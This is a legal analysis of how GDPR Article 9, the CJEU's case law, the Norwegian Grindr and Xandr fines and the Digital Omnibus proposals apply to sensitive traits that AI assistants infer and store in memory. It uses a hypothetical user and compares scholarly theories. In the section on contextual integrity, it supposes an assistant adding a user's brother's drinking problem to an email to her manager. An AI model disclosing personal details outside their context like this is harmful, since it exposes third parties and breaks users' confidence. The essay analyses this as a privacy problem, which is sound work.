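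Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a law-firm commentary, described the ruling as a significant expansion of Article 9. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022), a British legal blog post, noted that the judgment came after Brexit. Courts in the United Kingdom may therefore take it into account but do not have to follow it.

### Visits to dating, party and health websites

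Meta supplies tools, such as the Like button, that other companies build into their websites and apps. Through these tools it learned which sites Facebook users visited and linked the visits to their accounts. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from making this linking a condition of using Facebook. Meta challenged the ban in Düsseldorf, and the court there asked the CJEU whether a mere visit to a gay dating site, a party's website or a health site gave Meta special category data.

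In July 2023 the CJEU ruled in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that a social network processes special category data under the GDPR when it collects data on users' visits to other websites and apps, if that data allows someone to learn a sensitive fact about the user or anyone else. In some cases the visit alone could be enough, even if the user typed nothing.

The Court also rejected two defences that any profiling company might raise, namely that its conclusions are often mistaken and that it was not looking for sensitive information. Processing such data creates serious risks for people's fundamental rights, so the ban applies whatever the purpose of the processing and whether or not the information is correct.

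Someone who reads about depression may be ill, worried about a friend or writing an essay. In his opinion on the case, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos doubted whether it was "relevant (or always possible)" to separate people interested in a subject from those who belong to the group, according to JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*. But he thought that Meta did not necessarily process sensitive data, according to the Swiss site datenrecht.ch. The Court left it to the judges in Düsseldorf to check whether the data "actually" allowed anyone to learn sensitive facts.

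The Court also considered the case where a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and cannot separate them at the time of collection. It held that the ban then covers the whole batch if it contains "at least one sensitive data item" and no exception applies.

Meta could not rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public either. Visiting a website does not show an intention to make the visit public. Even pressing a Like button makes the information public only if the person has clearly chosen, with full knowledge, to show it to an unlimited number of people. The exception also never covers what one person reveals about another. The Court was similarly strict in October 2024, in a case brought by Max Schrems, the founder of noyb. It held that Schrems's mention of his homosexuality at a public event did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual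 orientation, gathered outside its platform, for personalised advertising.

Dana's private messages to her assistant are far less public than a click on a Like button. None of them fall under this exception, so a company that wants to keep them needs a different one.

### Medicines ordered through Amazon

The CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), better known as Lindenapotheke after the German pharmacy involved, considered whether online orders for non-prescription medicines contain health data. From 2017 the pharmacist ND used Amazon to sell medicines that need no prescription but that only pharmacies may sell. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines. DR, a competing pharmacist, sued to stop the sales until customers could consent beforehand to the use of their health data. Two German courts ruled in DR's favour, and ND appealed to the Federal Court of Justice,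 which referred the question to the CJEU.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU that orders for medicines do not count as health data (Fratini, 2024). The court disagreed, holding that data count as health data if they can reveal a person's health through "collation or deduction". An order can do this because it links a person whom the seller can identify to a medicine, and therefore to the conditions it treats.

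The Federal Court of Justice had objected that customers also buy medicines for other people. The CJEU answered that a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer is enough. Even if the medicine is for someone else, the data may reveal something about that person's health, for example when the customer has it sent to another address or mentions a relative in a message about the order. The CJEU also refused to treat some medicines as more revealing than others.

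Under the judgment, a seller can still offer medicines online if it obtains explicit consent after explaining precisely and clearly what it will do with the data, or if it can rely on the exception for health care under a contract with a health professional. An AI company that offers a general assistant is not providing health care, so explicit consent is its more realistic option.

The Court also decided that national law may allow competitors to sue over breaches of the GDPR. Where it does, an AI company could sue a competitor over its handling of users' health data, even if no user has complained.

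### When the inference is wrong or unintended

The CJEU applied the rule on false information in its December 2025 Russmedia decision, treating an advertisement as data about a woman's sex life although its claim about her was untrue. According to Schjødt, a Nordic law firm, an anonymous user of a Romanian marketplace posted the advertisement, which falsely presented the woman as a sex worker and included her real photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which runs the marketplace, removed it within about an hour of learning of it, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the data as a joint controller.

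An AI company therefore cannot escape Article 9 by showing that its system's inference was wrong. A wrong inference may also breach Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. Dana can ask the company to correct or erase a false entry. Correcting "is Jewish" would mean telling the company what she does believe, or whose party the caterers were for, but erasing it would not.

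Article 9 also applies to sensitive inferences that a developer never wanted its system to make. The developer's state of mind matters when an authority considers a fine, because the CJEU held in December 2023 that authorities may fine a controller only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company that offers a memory feature to millions of people who discuss their health with it would struggle to argue that it did not expect an entry about an illness. People who claim compensation must show that they suffered damage, which can include distress.

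### Dana's profile, line by line

The table below lists ten lines that Dana's profile might contain after a year. The middle column gives the most likely answer under the Court's judgments, although no court has ruled on an AI assistant's memory.

| Line in the profile | Special category data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a screen reader | Very likely | It points strongly to a visual or reading impairment |
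| Is blind or has low vision | Yes | It describes her health, even if she is in fact dyslexic |
| Keeps Friday evenings free | Unclear alone, likely beside the caterers | Data can reveal a trait in combination |
| Wants kosher caterers | Likely | It suggests the religion of Dana or of someone else |
| Is Jewish and observes the Sabbath | Yes | It names a belief, and probably an ethnic origin, even if the guess is wrong |
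| Saw no point in her work | Unclear | It is a weak sign of her mental health |
| Is depressed | Yes | It describes her mental health, with or without a diagnosis |
| Has a brother who drinks | Likely, if someone could identify him | Another person's health counts |
| Has a brother who is an alcoholic | Yes, if someone could identify him | It names a health condition |
| Is under strain from family duties | Unclear | Strain is not an illness but may point to one |

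Half of these answers depend on how strongly one fact suggests another. The CJEU has never said what probability is enough, so it is unclear whether the 75 per cent estimated earlier for Dana's Sabbath observance would be.

The rule on mixed data may make many of these distinctions unimportant. If Dana asks for a spreadsheet formula and advice about her brother in one message, and the company cannot separate the two requests when it receives them, the ban covers the whole message, including the formula. The same reasoning could extend to a background process that reads her entire chat history to write a summary.

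AI companies could reply that software can separate the two kinds of data. Anthropic's default setting keeps sensitive topics out of Claude's memory files, which suggests that this is possible to some extent. But the sorting happens after the company has received the message, and the Court's test concerns the time of collection. A company could still argue that it may lawfully use the filtered memory files, whatever the status of the original chats. The Court has not yet addressed that argument.

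### Grindr and the record fine on Xandr

Norway, which is not in the EU but applies the GDPR, has the clearest example of an authority enforcing the broad reading. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, was sharing its users' data with advertising companies. It also complained about five recipients, including Xandr and Twitter's MoPub. *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021), the data protection authority's decision, lists IP addresses and advertising IDs, which are numbers that let advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps, among the data that the council found Grindr had shared.

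In December 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner. Grindr replied that using its app does not in itself reveal a sexual orientation, and accused the authority of making "ill-founded, sweeping, and discriminatory assumptions" about its users. Norway's Privacy Appeals Board disagreed. According to Sourcepoint's *Norway DPA's privacy fine against Grindr affirmed on appeal*, the board accepted that the data did not show anyone's precise orientation, but found that a Grindr user very likely belongs to a sexual minority, which was enough for the data to be protected as information about sexual orientation.

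Grindr then lost in the Oslo District Court in July 2024 and in the Borgarting Court of Appeal in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5M Grindr fine for data sharing violations*. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* reports that the appeal judges held that Grindr disclosed users' sexual orientation by telling advertisers that they used its app. The judges also rejected users' consent because people had to agree in order to use the service. Grindr did not appeal further, according to the law firm CMS, so the fine stands.

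The case against Xandr took almost seven years. Xandr, now part of Microsoft, ran auctions for advertising space. When someone opened an app, Xandr's software offered the space to advertisers, along with data about the user, and sold it within a fraction of a second. On 2 October 2026 the authority fined Xandr 92 million kroner, about €8.5 million. Digi.no's *Datatilsynet gir Microsoft-selskap rekordbot* (2026) called the fine a record.

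The European Data Protection Board's summary *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) reports that Xandr processed at least the fact that people were using Grindr, their advertising IDs and their IP addresses. The Norwegian authority held that these were data concerning sexual orientation, so Xandr needed explicit consent. The authority did not have to show that Xandr had ever labelled anyone as gay.

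Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports from the decision that the authority rejected this argument because Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. The authority wrote that "accountability cannot be outsourced", and that each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid. It also found that Xandr had deleted records of its data processing, knowing it was under investigation.

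By the same reasoning, an AI company that is a joint controller with the maker of a connected app could not simply rely on the consent the app maker had collected.

The authority based the maximum fine on Xandr's own revenue, which gave a ceiling of €20 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so using Microsoft's turnover would have put the ceiling in the billions. Chen (2026) reported in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* that Xandr had three weeks to appeal. In a separate 2024 complaint, noyb objected to Xandr's use of data on people's religion, sexuality and health (Meyer, 2024, *Microsoft ad-tech subsidiary is breaking EU law*).

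These decisions show that authorities and courts will treat a single ordinary fact, the name of an app someone uses, as sensitive. They give less guidance on weaker proxies. Grindr describes itself as a service for sexual minorities, so few people are likely to use it for another reason. An order from a kosher caterer is weaker evidence of the customer's own religion.

### Data from which nobody has drawn the inference

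It is unsettled whether ordinary data become special category data merely because someone could draw a sensitive inference from them, even if nobody has. The wording of the pharmacy judgment suggests that they do, since the CJEU found it enough that data are capable of revealing a person's health. The Court did not ask whether ND, who sold and sent the medicines, had ever drawn conclusions about his customers. In OT's case, nobody could have drawn any from his declaration, because he had not filed one.

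Other passages point to a higher threshold. The Düsseldorf judges had to check whether Meta's data "actually" allowed someone to learn a sensitive fact, and in the pharmacy case the Court referred to a degree of probability without saying how high it must be. In both the Lithuanian and the German pharmacy case, the link between the data and the trait was also common knowledge, since anyone can usually guess a person's sex from a first name or look up what a medicine treats. Strong proxies therefore appear to count as sensitive data even if nobody uses them, but it is unclear whether weak ones, such as Dana's Friday evenings, do.

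The CJEU has also not said who must be able to draw the inference. A stranger who reads a chat log may notice nothing, while a company with a language model could search a year of messages for signs of illness in seconds. For the similar question of whether data identify a person, recital 26 of the GDPR takes account of the means that the controller or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. The CJEU could adopt the same test for sensitive inferences. The test would exclude far-fetched deductions, but it would give little relief to AI companies, whose products are designed to draw conclusions from text. It could also turn an old chat log into special category data as models improve, even if the log itself had not changed.

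Whether a trait must actually be inferred, or only be inferable, would determine when an AI company needs explicit consent. If it is enough that a trait could be inferred, much of Dana's chat history was special category data from the moment she typed it, and OpenAI's usual legal grounds for personalising ChatGPT would be insufficient. If someone has to draw the inference first, the company could store her messages under the ordinary rules, and Article 9 would apply only once a background process began to write "observes the Sabbath".

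Supporters of the broad reading can object that this would protect Dana too late. A thief who copied her messages could use his own model to infer her religion, even if the company had never tried to do so.

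## The view that only data that directly reveals a trait should count

Critics of the broad reading want Article 9 to cover only data that reveal a sensitive trait directly. On their view, the sentence "I am a Muslim" would be special category data, but a request for halal restaurants would be ordinary personal data, even though most people would guess the user's religion from it. Under the GDPR's general rules, the company would still need a lawful basis to process the request and would have to tell the user how it uses the data, but it would not need explicit consent.

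The European Commission adopted this view in a November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus but left it out of the published proposal. The view is most persuasive as an objection to the idea that data can be sensitive before anyone has drawn a conclusion from them.

### Names, addresses and food orders

Almost any fact about a person changes the probability that they have one of the sensitive traits listed in Article 9. A surname can suggest an ethnic origin, and an address near a synagogue can suggest a religion. A ban that covered all such facts would cover nearly all personal data, so Article 9 would no longer set apart a special category.

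The CJEU has not gone that far, but without a fixed threshold a cautious company has to treat weak clues as sensitive. In the invented figures for Dana's assistant, 200 of 10,000 users are Sabbath-observant Jews, and 180 of those keep Friday evenings free. So do 1,470 of the other 9,800. The line "keeps Friday evenings free" would appear in 1,650 profiles and point to the right religion in 180 of them. If the line were special category data, the company would need explicit consent from all 1,650 people, most of whom keep the evening free for other reasons, such as a choir or a football team.

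Small businesses would face the same problem. Under the reasoning in the pharmacy judgment, a kosher caterer may need each customer's explicit consent before saving an order next to a delivery address. This consent would do little for the customer, since the caterer cannot deliver the food without the address.

Defenders of the broad reading can reply that a list of people who order kosher food is dangerous whatever the caterer intends. The Dutch clerks who recorded residents' religion in the 1930s did not intend persecution either. However, those registers recorded religion explicitly, so even a narrow Article 9 would have covered them. The caterer's list is a less accurate record of religion, though a persecutor without a register might well use it.

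### Companies that never look for the trait

Under the CJEU's judgments, the ban applies equally to a caterer who saves orders to deliver them and to a data broker who sorts the same customers by religion. Critics consider this disproportionate because the broker creates a much greater risk.

The argument works better for caterers than for AI companies. A caterer who wanted to profile customers would have to start doing something new. An assistant passes stored lines to a model that draws conclusions as part of answering. If Dana asks for a present for her 13-year-old nephew, the model may suggest a bar mitzvah gift because of the caterers, even though nobody at the company decided to look for Jewish users. The company's good intentions also do not bind a firm that later buys it.

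### Searching for traits in order to avoid them

A broad ban can also push a company to make the inferences that the ban is meant to prevent. If an AI company wants to keep religion out of its memory feature, its software has to check whether each message reveals a belief. To catch "find me kosher caterers", the filter has to connect kosher food with Judaism, and it works better the more such proxies it includes. This check also uses personal data, and Article 9 has no obvious exception for it.

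Asking for consent raises a similar difficulty. If the company asks only the users whose data look sensitive, it has to tell Dana that her calendar suggests a religion. It can avoid this by asking everyone, but then it also has to ask the 1,470 people with other plans on Fridays.

The campaign group noyb opposes the narrow reading but accepts part of this argument. Its commentary on the leaked Commission draft, *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy*, calls it understandable that companies find it hard to separate sensitive data from the rest.

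Having to search messages for sensitive traits is a smaller problem in practice than it sounds. A filter can refuse to save a line about religion without recording any conclusion about Dana's religion, and the check takes a moment, while a saved entry can last for years. A rule limited to data that directly reveals a trait would still require searching, because a company would have to find "I have cancer" among millions of messages, although that is easier than spotting a proxy.

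### The draft that leaked in November 2025

The Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus after businesses complained that the EU's digital rules were fragmented and hard to follow. Drafts became public in early November 2025. One draft amendment limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals in relation to a specific data subject" a listed trait. Another limited health data to data that directly reveals information specifically about a person's health status. The drafts kept the existing protection for genetic data and for biometric data used for identification.

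The drafters explained in a recital that proportionality requires a restriction to go no further than its aim requires, so a ban is justified only where processing could create significant risks. For most of the listed traits, they saw no such risk where someone could infer the trait "only by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". They also saw none where the sensitive information did not concern a specific person with certainty. In both situations, they thought the GDPR's general principles and ordinary lawful bases were enough.

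The recital closely follows the wording the CJEU used to extend the ban in OT's case, but reverses its effect. The requirement of certainty also contradicts the pharmacy judgment, in which a degree of probability was enough. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), called the amendment a marked departure from current practice.

Applied to an assistant, the draft would have removed some doubts and created others:

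| Data in the assistant | Under the CJEU's judgments | Under the leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| "I have depression" | Covered | Covered |
| "I take antidepressants" | Covered | Unclear, because doctors also prescribe them for pain |
| "I use a screen reader" | Very likely covered | Probably not covered |
| "Find me kosher caterers" | Likely covered | Not covered |
| Saved entry "is Jewish and observes the Sabbath" | Covered | Unclear |

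The last line matters most for memory. The saved entry states a religion, so it directly reveals one to anyone who reads it. But the system inferred that religion and may be wrong, which seems to bring the entry within the recital's reasons for leaving data out. Gibson Dunn read the draft to mean that inferred characteristics would no longer automatically count as sensitive, so some still could.

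"Directly" is also a matter of degree. "I go to dialysis on Tuesdays" does not mention kidney failure, but most readers would infer it immediately. Courts would have had to decide how many steps of common knowledge make a conclusion indirect, much as they now have to decide how probable a conclusion must be. The narrow wording would have lowered companies' costs in most easy cases, but courts would still have had to settle the hard ones.

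### noyb's objections and the employer who infers an illness

noyb's main answer to the drafters was that people who keep a trait to themselves are often the ones who most need protection. Under the draft, someone who told a company about her cancer would have the protection of Article 9. Someone who said nothing, and whose cancer the company worked out, would lose it.

One of noyb's examples is an employer who uses statistics on bathroom breaks to deduce that an employee is sick. Similarly, if the tracker in a company van shows it parked outside a dialysis clinic three mornings a week, the employer can infer kidney failure from location data alone. At present the employer needs an Article 9 exception, such as one based on employment law. Under the draft, the employer could have claimed a legitimate interest in planning shifts, subject to first carrying out its own balancing test. Laws against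 disability discrimination would still apply, but the driver would have to find out about the inference before invoking them.

This example is persuasive because the employer sets out to discover the illness. The overbreadth argument is about firms that have no interest in the trait, but the draft would have exempted both the employer and these firms from the ban. A rule could distinguish them by what the controller is trying to learn, as some other laws do.

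noyb also described cases from its own work and from the courts. One woman had lost a child during pregnancy and had never mentioned the pregnancy online. Advertising systems deduced it anyway and went on showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been. The Austrian postal service estimated which party people might vote for, partly from location data, and sold addresses for party advertising; it was eventually fined €16 million, according to noyb.

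noyb says that in practice it has hardly seen a case in which the sensitive data were directly revealed, and concludes that Article 9 would largely have lost its purpose. Its caseload probably exaggerates this, since people seldom complain about information they gave openly. AI assistants hold a great deal of such information, because users describe their illnesses in full sentences, and the draft would have left that protected. noyb's stronger point concerns systems that never produce a sentence at all. An advertising system can group people who behave alike without labelling anyone pregnant or gay, and still treat them as if it had. The compressed user models that some assistants may rely on raise the same difficulty.

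noyb made a legal objection as well. The word "revealing" in Article 9 comes from Convention 108, which every EU member state has signed, and noyb argued that a narrower rule would breach the treaty. The Commission had a possible answer. The treaty requires only appropriate safeguards, and the GDPR's general rules might qualify. No court had to decide the point, because the Commission withdrew the wording within weeks.

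### The exception for leftover data

The proposal that the Commission published on 19 November 2025 did not change the scope of Article 9, so the CJEU's judgments still determine which inferred traits the article covers. The proposal did keep another change from the leaked draft, a new exception for processing special category data in the development and operation of an AI system or AI model.

The exception addresses the problem of searching for sensitive data. Developers train models on enormous collections of text that are bound to include other people's illnesses and beliefs. Under the leaked draft, a company must first take appropriate measures to avoid collecting such data. If it still finds some in its training or test data, or in the system itself, it must remove that data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the company must at least stop the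 data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. Under the accompanying recital, the exception does not apply if the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

A separate article would let companies rely on legitimate interests to process ordinary personal data when developing and operating AI. This would settle a long argument about whether they may train models without consent.

noyb objected that the exception for sensitive data requires no balancing of the company's interests against the individual's, whereas the rule for ordinary data does. Sensitive data could therefore end up with less protection than a shoe size. That overlooks the duty to remove the data, which applies to no shoe size, but the duty has soft edges, since the company itself judges what is appropriate and what effort is disproportionate.

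noyb also warned of an "AI wildcard", by which a company could lawfully hold data in an AI system that it could not hold in a traditional database. Latvia raised a similar concern in comments to the Council of the EU, the body in which member states' governments negotiate laws. It argued that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality, meaning that the same rules apply whatever tool a company uses.

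### From the joint opinion to the Council's position

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they opposed a proposed change to the definition of personal data and saw no need for the new article on legitimate interests. They were milder on sensitive data, where they asked for clarity about how far the exception for incidental or leftover data would reach.

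By then, governments had begun their own revision in the Council. Their first compromise text removed several of the Commission's changes, including the one to the definition of personal data, and EDRi welcomed the removals in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June the governments had worked through five such texts, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

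The May 2026 text contained the change most relevant to AI assistants. Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* that, under this text, the exception for developing AI should not cover data collected through "prompts", the requests that users type. A company that could not erase such data without disproportionate effort would have to protect them against any further processing.

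The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes its exception for sensitive data as narrow. Such data may be present only incidentally, as a residue in training data, and companies may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. The Council also kept the article on legitimate interests, now numbered 88 bis, and attached the right to object to that article.

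Cornelißen and noyb disagree about how much that article would allow. Cornelißen writes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. In *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, noyb argues that the text in effect presumes that the company's interest prevails, and its founder, Max Schrems, calls the result "digital expropriation".

The sources also seem to disagree about Germany. noyb says the change passed with German support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both may be right. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe were mainly about cookies and trade secrets, so Germany could have backed the AI provisions and still rejected the package.

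The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart in October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the website GDPR-OMNIBUS. Once Parliament has agreed, its negotiators will meet those of the Council and the Commission in closed talks known as a trilogue, where any line can still change. Heads of government had asked for a deal before the end of 2026, which is no longer possible on this timetable.

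### Whether "operation of AI" could cover an assistant's memory

Under the Commission's wording, an AI company could argue that the exception extends to memory, because it covers the "operation" of an AI system as well as its development. An assistant is plainly operating when it answers Dana and recalls that she uses a screen reader. noyb complained that the draft never defined "operation" and asked what it could mean other than processing.

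The conditions make the argument hard to sustain for saved entries. The exception covers leftover data that a company tried to avoid, whereas a memory feature saves details because they are useful. An entry such as "is blind or has low vision" is also easy to delete, unlike a fact that a model has absorbed in training, so the company could not claim that deletion would take disproportionate effort. The fallback would not help either, because it forbids using the data to produce outputs, which is a memory entry's only purpose.

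The exception could still help a company that tries to keep sensitive subjects out of memory. Suppose its filter misses Dana's late-night message and a background process writes "shows signs of depression" into her summary. The company did not want the entry, so under the Commission's wording the exception might cover the period before anyone noticed it. After that, the company would have to remove it. The original chats are harder to fit within the exception because the company keeps them deliberately, so that Dana can reread them, even if it has no interest in her health.

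The Council's version is narrower. If the exception covers only residual data in training sets, as Cornelißen describes it, then an assistant's memory falls outside it unless the company also trains models on its users' chats. The May wording on prompts would restrict the exception even then, since nearly everything Dana has told her assistant was a prompt. Neither Cornelißen nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions prompts when summarising the October position, so it is unclear from their accounts whether that restriction survived. Either way, a company that wanted to remember Dana's disability or religion would most likely still need her explicit consent.

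The article on legitimate interests would matter more for the rest of Dana's profile. It covers the operation of AI and is not limited to leftover data, so a company could rely on it to remember her home town or her taste in music. If the Commission had kept the words "directly reveals", much of what an assistant infers about her would have fallen under that article too. The assistant could have deduced her religion from the caterers and used it without asking her. Dana would have had a right to object, but she could have used it only if she knew about the deduction.

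## The view that use and setting matter more than the kind of data

The broad and narrow readings of Article 9 differ over how much data should count as sensitive, but both start from the same list of traits. Other scholars would start with what happens to the data, because a rule based only on the kind of fact treats harmless and harmful uses alike. Dana's need for image descriptions does her no harm when the assistant uses it to describe a photograph, but she could lose a job opportunity if it appears in an application letter.

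### Solove's case against lists

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American law professor Daniel Solove calls the special protection of sensitive data "a dead end". He argues that the categories are arbitrary, that no coherent theory explains the list, and that many categories have unclear boundaries. Ordinary data can also serve as a proxy for sensitive data, and machine learning has made this easy. Like the critics of the broad reading, Solove warns that protecting such ordinary data too could make nearly all personal data sensitive, and that most organisations would already be breaking the law.

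Solove agrees that some situations need stricter rules than others, but he wants the strictness to depend on the harm and risk of collecting, using or passing on the data. The CJEU's reading treats the kosher caterer and the data broker alike. Under Solove's approach, the caterer could save orders under light rules, while a broker who sorted the same customers by religion would face strict ones.

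Judging data by its use and setting can also protect facts that no list of sensitive data includes. The GDPR treats a home address as ordinary data, but it may be the most dangerous detail in the profile of a woman hiding from a violent former partner. Her assistant can safely use the address to find a nearby pharmacy, but including it in a public post could get her killed.

### Five elements of an information flow

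Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, began with a different problem, the surveillance of people in public places. Her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that different principles govern how goods are distributed in different spheres of life. She argued that each setting likewise has its own norms for information, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks them.

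Some of these norms concern what people may reveal in a setting, and others concern who may pass it on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that it is appropriate for patients to discuss their physical condition in a medical setting, but not their salary. Norms about passing information on allow patients to tell a doctor about an illness without their employer hearing of it.

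In Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a norm has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as that the recipient keeps it confidential or that the subject has agreed.

Suppose Dana asks the assistant how to help her brother, and some weeks later tells it to write to her manager and request Thursday afternoon off. The system finds the old conversation and adds that she needs the time to support her brother, who has a drinking problem.

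| Element | Asking for advice | Email to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dana | The assistant, writing as Dana |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company behind it | Dana's manager |
| Subject | Her brother | Her brother |
| Type of information | His drinking | His drinking |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get advice | Without his knowledge, to explain an absence |

Both columns have the same subject and type of information. If someone could identify the brother, both flows probably involve health data, so a list of sensitive data types gives no reason to treat the email as worse. Contextual integrity gives one, because the recipient and the condition have changed.

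*Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from a 2025 course on trustworthy AI, gives a template for finding out what people consider acceptable. Here, the question would be whether it is acceptable for an assistant to tell a woman's manager about her brother's drinking without his consent. Researchers can ask people many versions of the question, changing one element at a time. Most people would probably object to this version, but fewer would mind if the recipient were the brother's doctor. Changing the type of information also suggests a better email to the manager, since "I need the afternoon for a family matter" would be enough.

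Dana can delete the sentence before she sends the draft to the manager. But she may miss it in a long message, and an assistant with permission to send email could send the draft without her. Researchers have built benchmarks to count such out-of-place disclosures.

The GDPR already contains part of this idea in Article 5, which requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A broad purpose weakens this rule. If the company states its purpose as "personalisation", it can argue that both the advice and the email fall within it.

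### Settings without settled norms

An AI assistant has no established norms of its own, so what it may do with personal information depends on the human role one compares it with. A secretary may use almost anything the boss has mentioned to write a letter, but a counsellor may use what a client says only within counselling. Dana treated the assistant as a counsellor in one conversation and as a secretary in another, and the system kept a single memory for both.

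Norms can also shift to suit whoever has the power to change behaviour. If assistants routinely carried family matters into work emails, users would come to expect it. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't require accepting every habit, since the lecture slides define an appropriate flow as one that follows legitimate norms. But someone still has to decide which norms are legitimate, and a court may find that harder than reading a list.

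*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* opens its critique by defining a Trojan horse as a program that looks useful but hides a harmful function. Even so, it describes earlier privacy scholarship as worse. Most legal scholars had accepted that companies could use data however they liked if their terms of service disclosed it, even though consumers do not read or understand them.

Inferred attributes are harder to fit into the theory. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* argues that language models take information beyond the setting where people shared it and put it to uses they could not reasonably anticipate. No one told the assistant that Dana observes the Sabbath. It inferred this from her scheduling request and her question about caterers.

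### A duty to justify inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), propose rules for that step. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct, delete or move them than they have over data they supplied. They argue that EU case law gave people some control over the data that goes into processing, but very little over how a company evaluates them. Their criticism of Article 9 is partly out of date because the CJEU has applied its ban to inferred traits since 2022. The ban still doesn't require a company to show that an inference makes sense.

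Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal covers "high-risk inferences". An inference qualifies if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. It also qualifies if it is hard to verify and someone uses it for an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. They considered requiring both conditions but thought that would set the threshold too high.

Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Because this requirement applies only at scale, companies could still test new methods. The company should also disclose when it relies on proxies for sensitive traits or on links people would not expect, such as a link between the way someone clicks and their creditworthiness.

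The entry "is depressed" would count as high-risk for Dana because it invades her privacy, even if nobody used it to make a decision. The company would have to explain why one message and the hour she sent it are a fair basis for a statement about her mental health, why an assistant that plans her week needs such a statement, and how often such guesses are right. For the Sabbath entry, the earlier invented figure of 75 per cent would not be enough on its own, because it assumes that the two clues are independent. The entry "likes short answers" would need no justification.

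Dana could also challenge an inference afterwards. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish verifiable statements, such as that someone owns a home, from predictions, such as that someone will default on a loan within five years. A person can disprove a verifiable statement, but can only challenge a prediction by arguing that the data were irrelevant, incomplete or unreliable, or by adding information that points the other way. The company could still keep its prediction, because their proposal leaves private firms free to make their own judgements.

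Germany once had a rule of this kind for credit scoring. Section 28b of its data protection act required scientifically sound methods, relevant data and lawful sources. A lender could not base a prediction solely on an address, and had to tell people if it used their address at all.

The proposal is easier to apply to credit scoring than to conversation, however, because a lender calculates one score by one method, while an assistant may draw dozens of small conclusions to answer a single question. A company could perhaps justify each type of entry it saves to memory, but not every passing assumption in a reply, so the proposal suits saved profiles better than the answers themselves.

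Wachter and Mittelstadt write that companies should never collect sensitive data without the user's explicit consent. But they object to using sensitivity to decide how much protection data deserve when a company can infer so much from them.

### The defence of lists

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, disagrees that the categories are arbitrary. In *Sensitive Information* (2015), he surveyed dozens of laws and found that the information they treat as sensitive is connected to harms that individuals suffer. A list of sensitive categories is therefore a judgement about harm that legislators have made in advance. To keep the list current, Ohm recommended threat modelling, a computer security method in which analysts work out who might attack a system and how. His own analysis led him to propose adding location data and some kinds of metadata, such as records of who contacted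 whom.

Acting in advance matters because harm from data, like a landlord's discriminatory motive, is hard to prove afterwards. If Dana falls for a fraud, she can seldom show which database supplied the details. Solove himself documents this difficulty in *Risk and Anxiety*, written with the law professor Danielle Citron. The paper criticises American courts for dismissing the harm done by data breaches. In its opening example, thieves steal people's bank details and the victims sue over the increased risk of fraud.

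When the law lists sensitive kinds of data, an authority can act before anyone is harmed. In the Xandr case, the breach was processing data about sexual orientation without valid consent, whether or not any Grindr user was harmed.

*Focusing Privacy Law* (Ohm, 2025) adds that laws listing particular kinds of data change how companies work. Illinois's biometric privacy law of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and forbids selling either. A company covered by such a law has to find the listed data, label them and handle them separately, and may put one lawyer in charge of all requests to use them. A rule about uses leaves more of these choices to the company.

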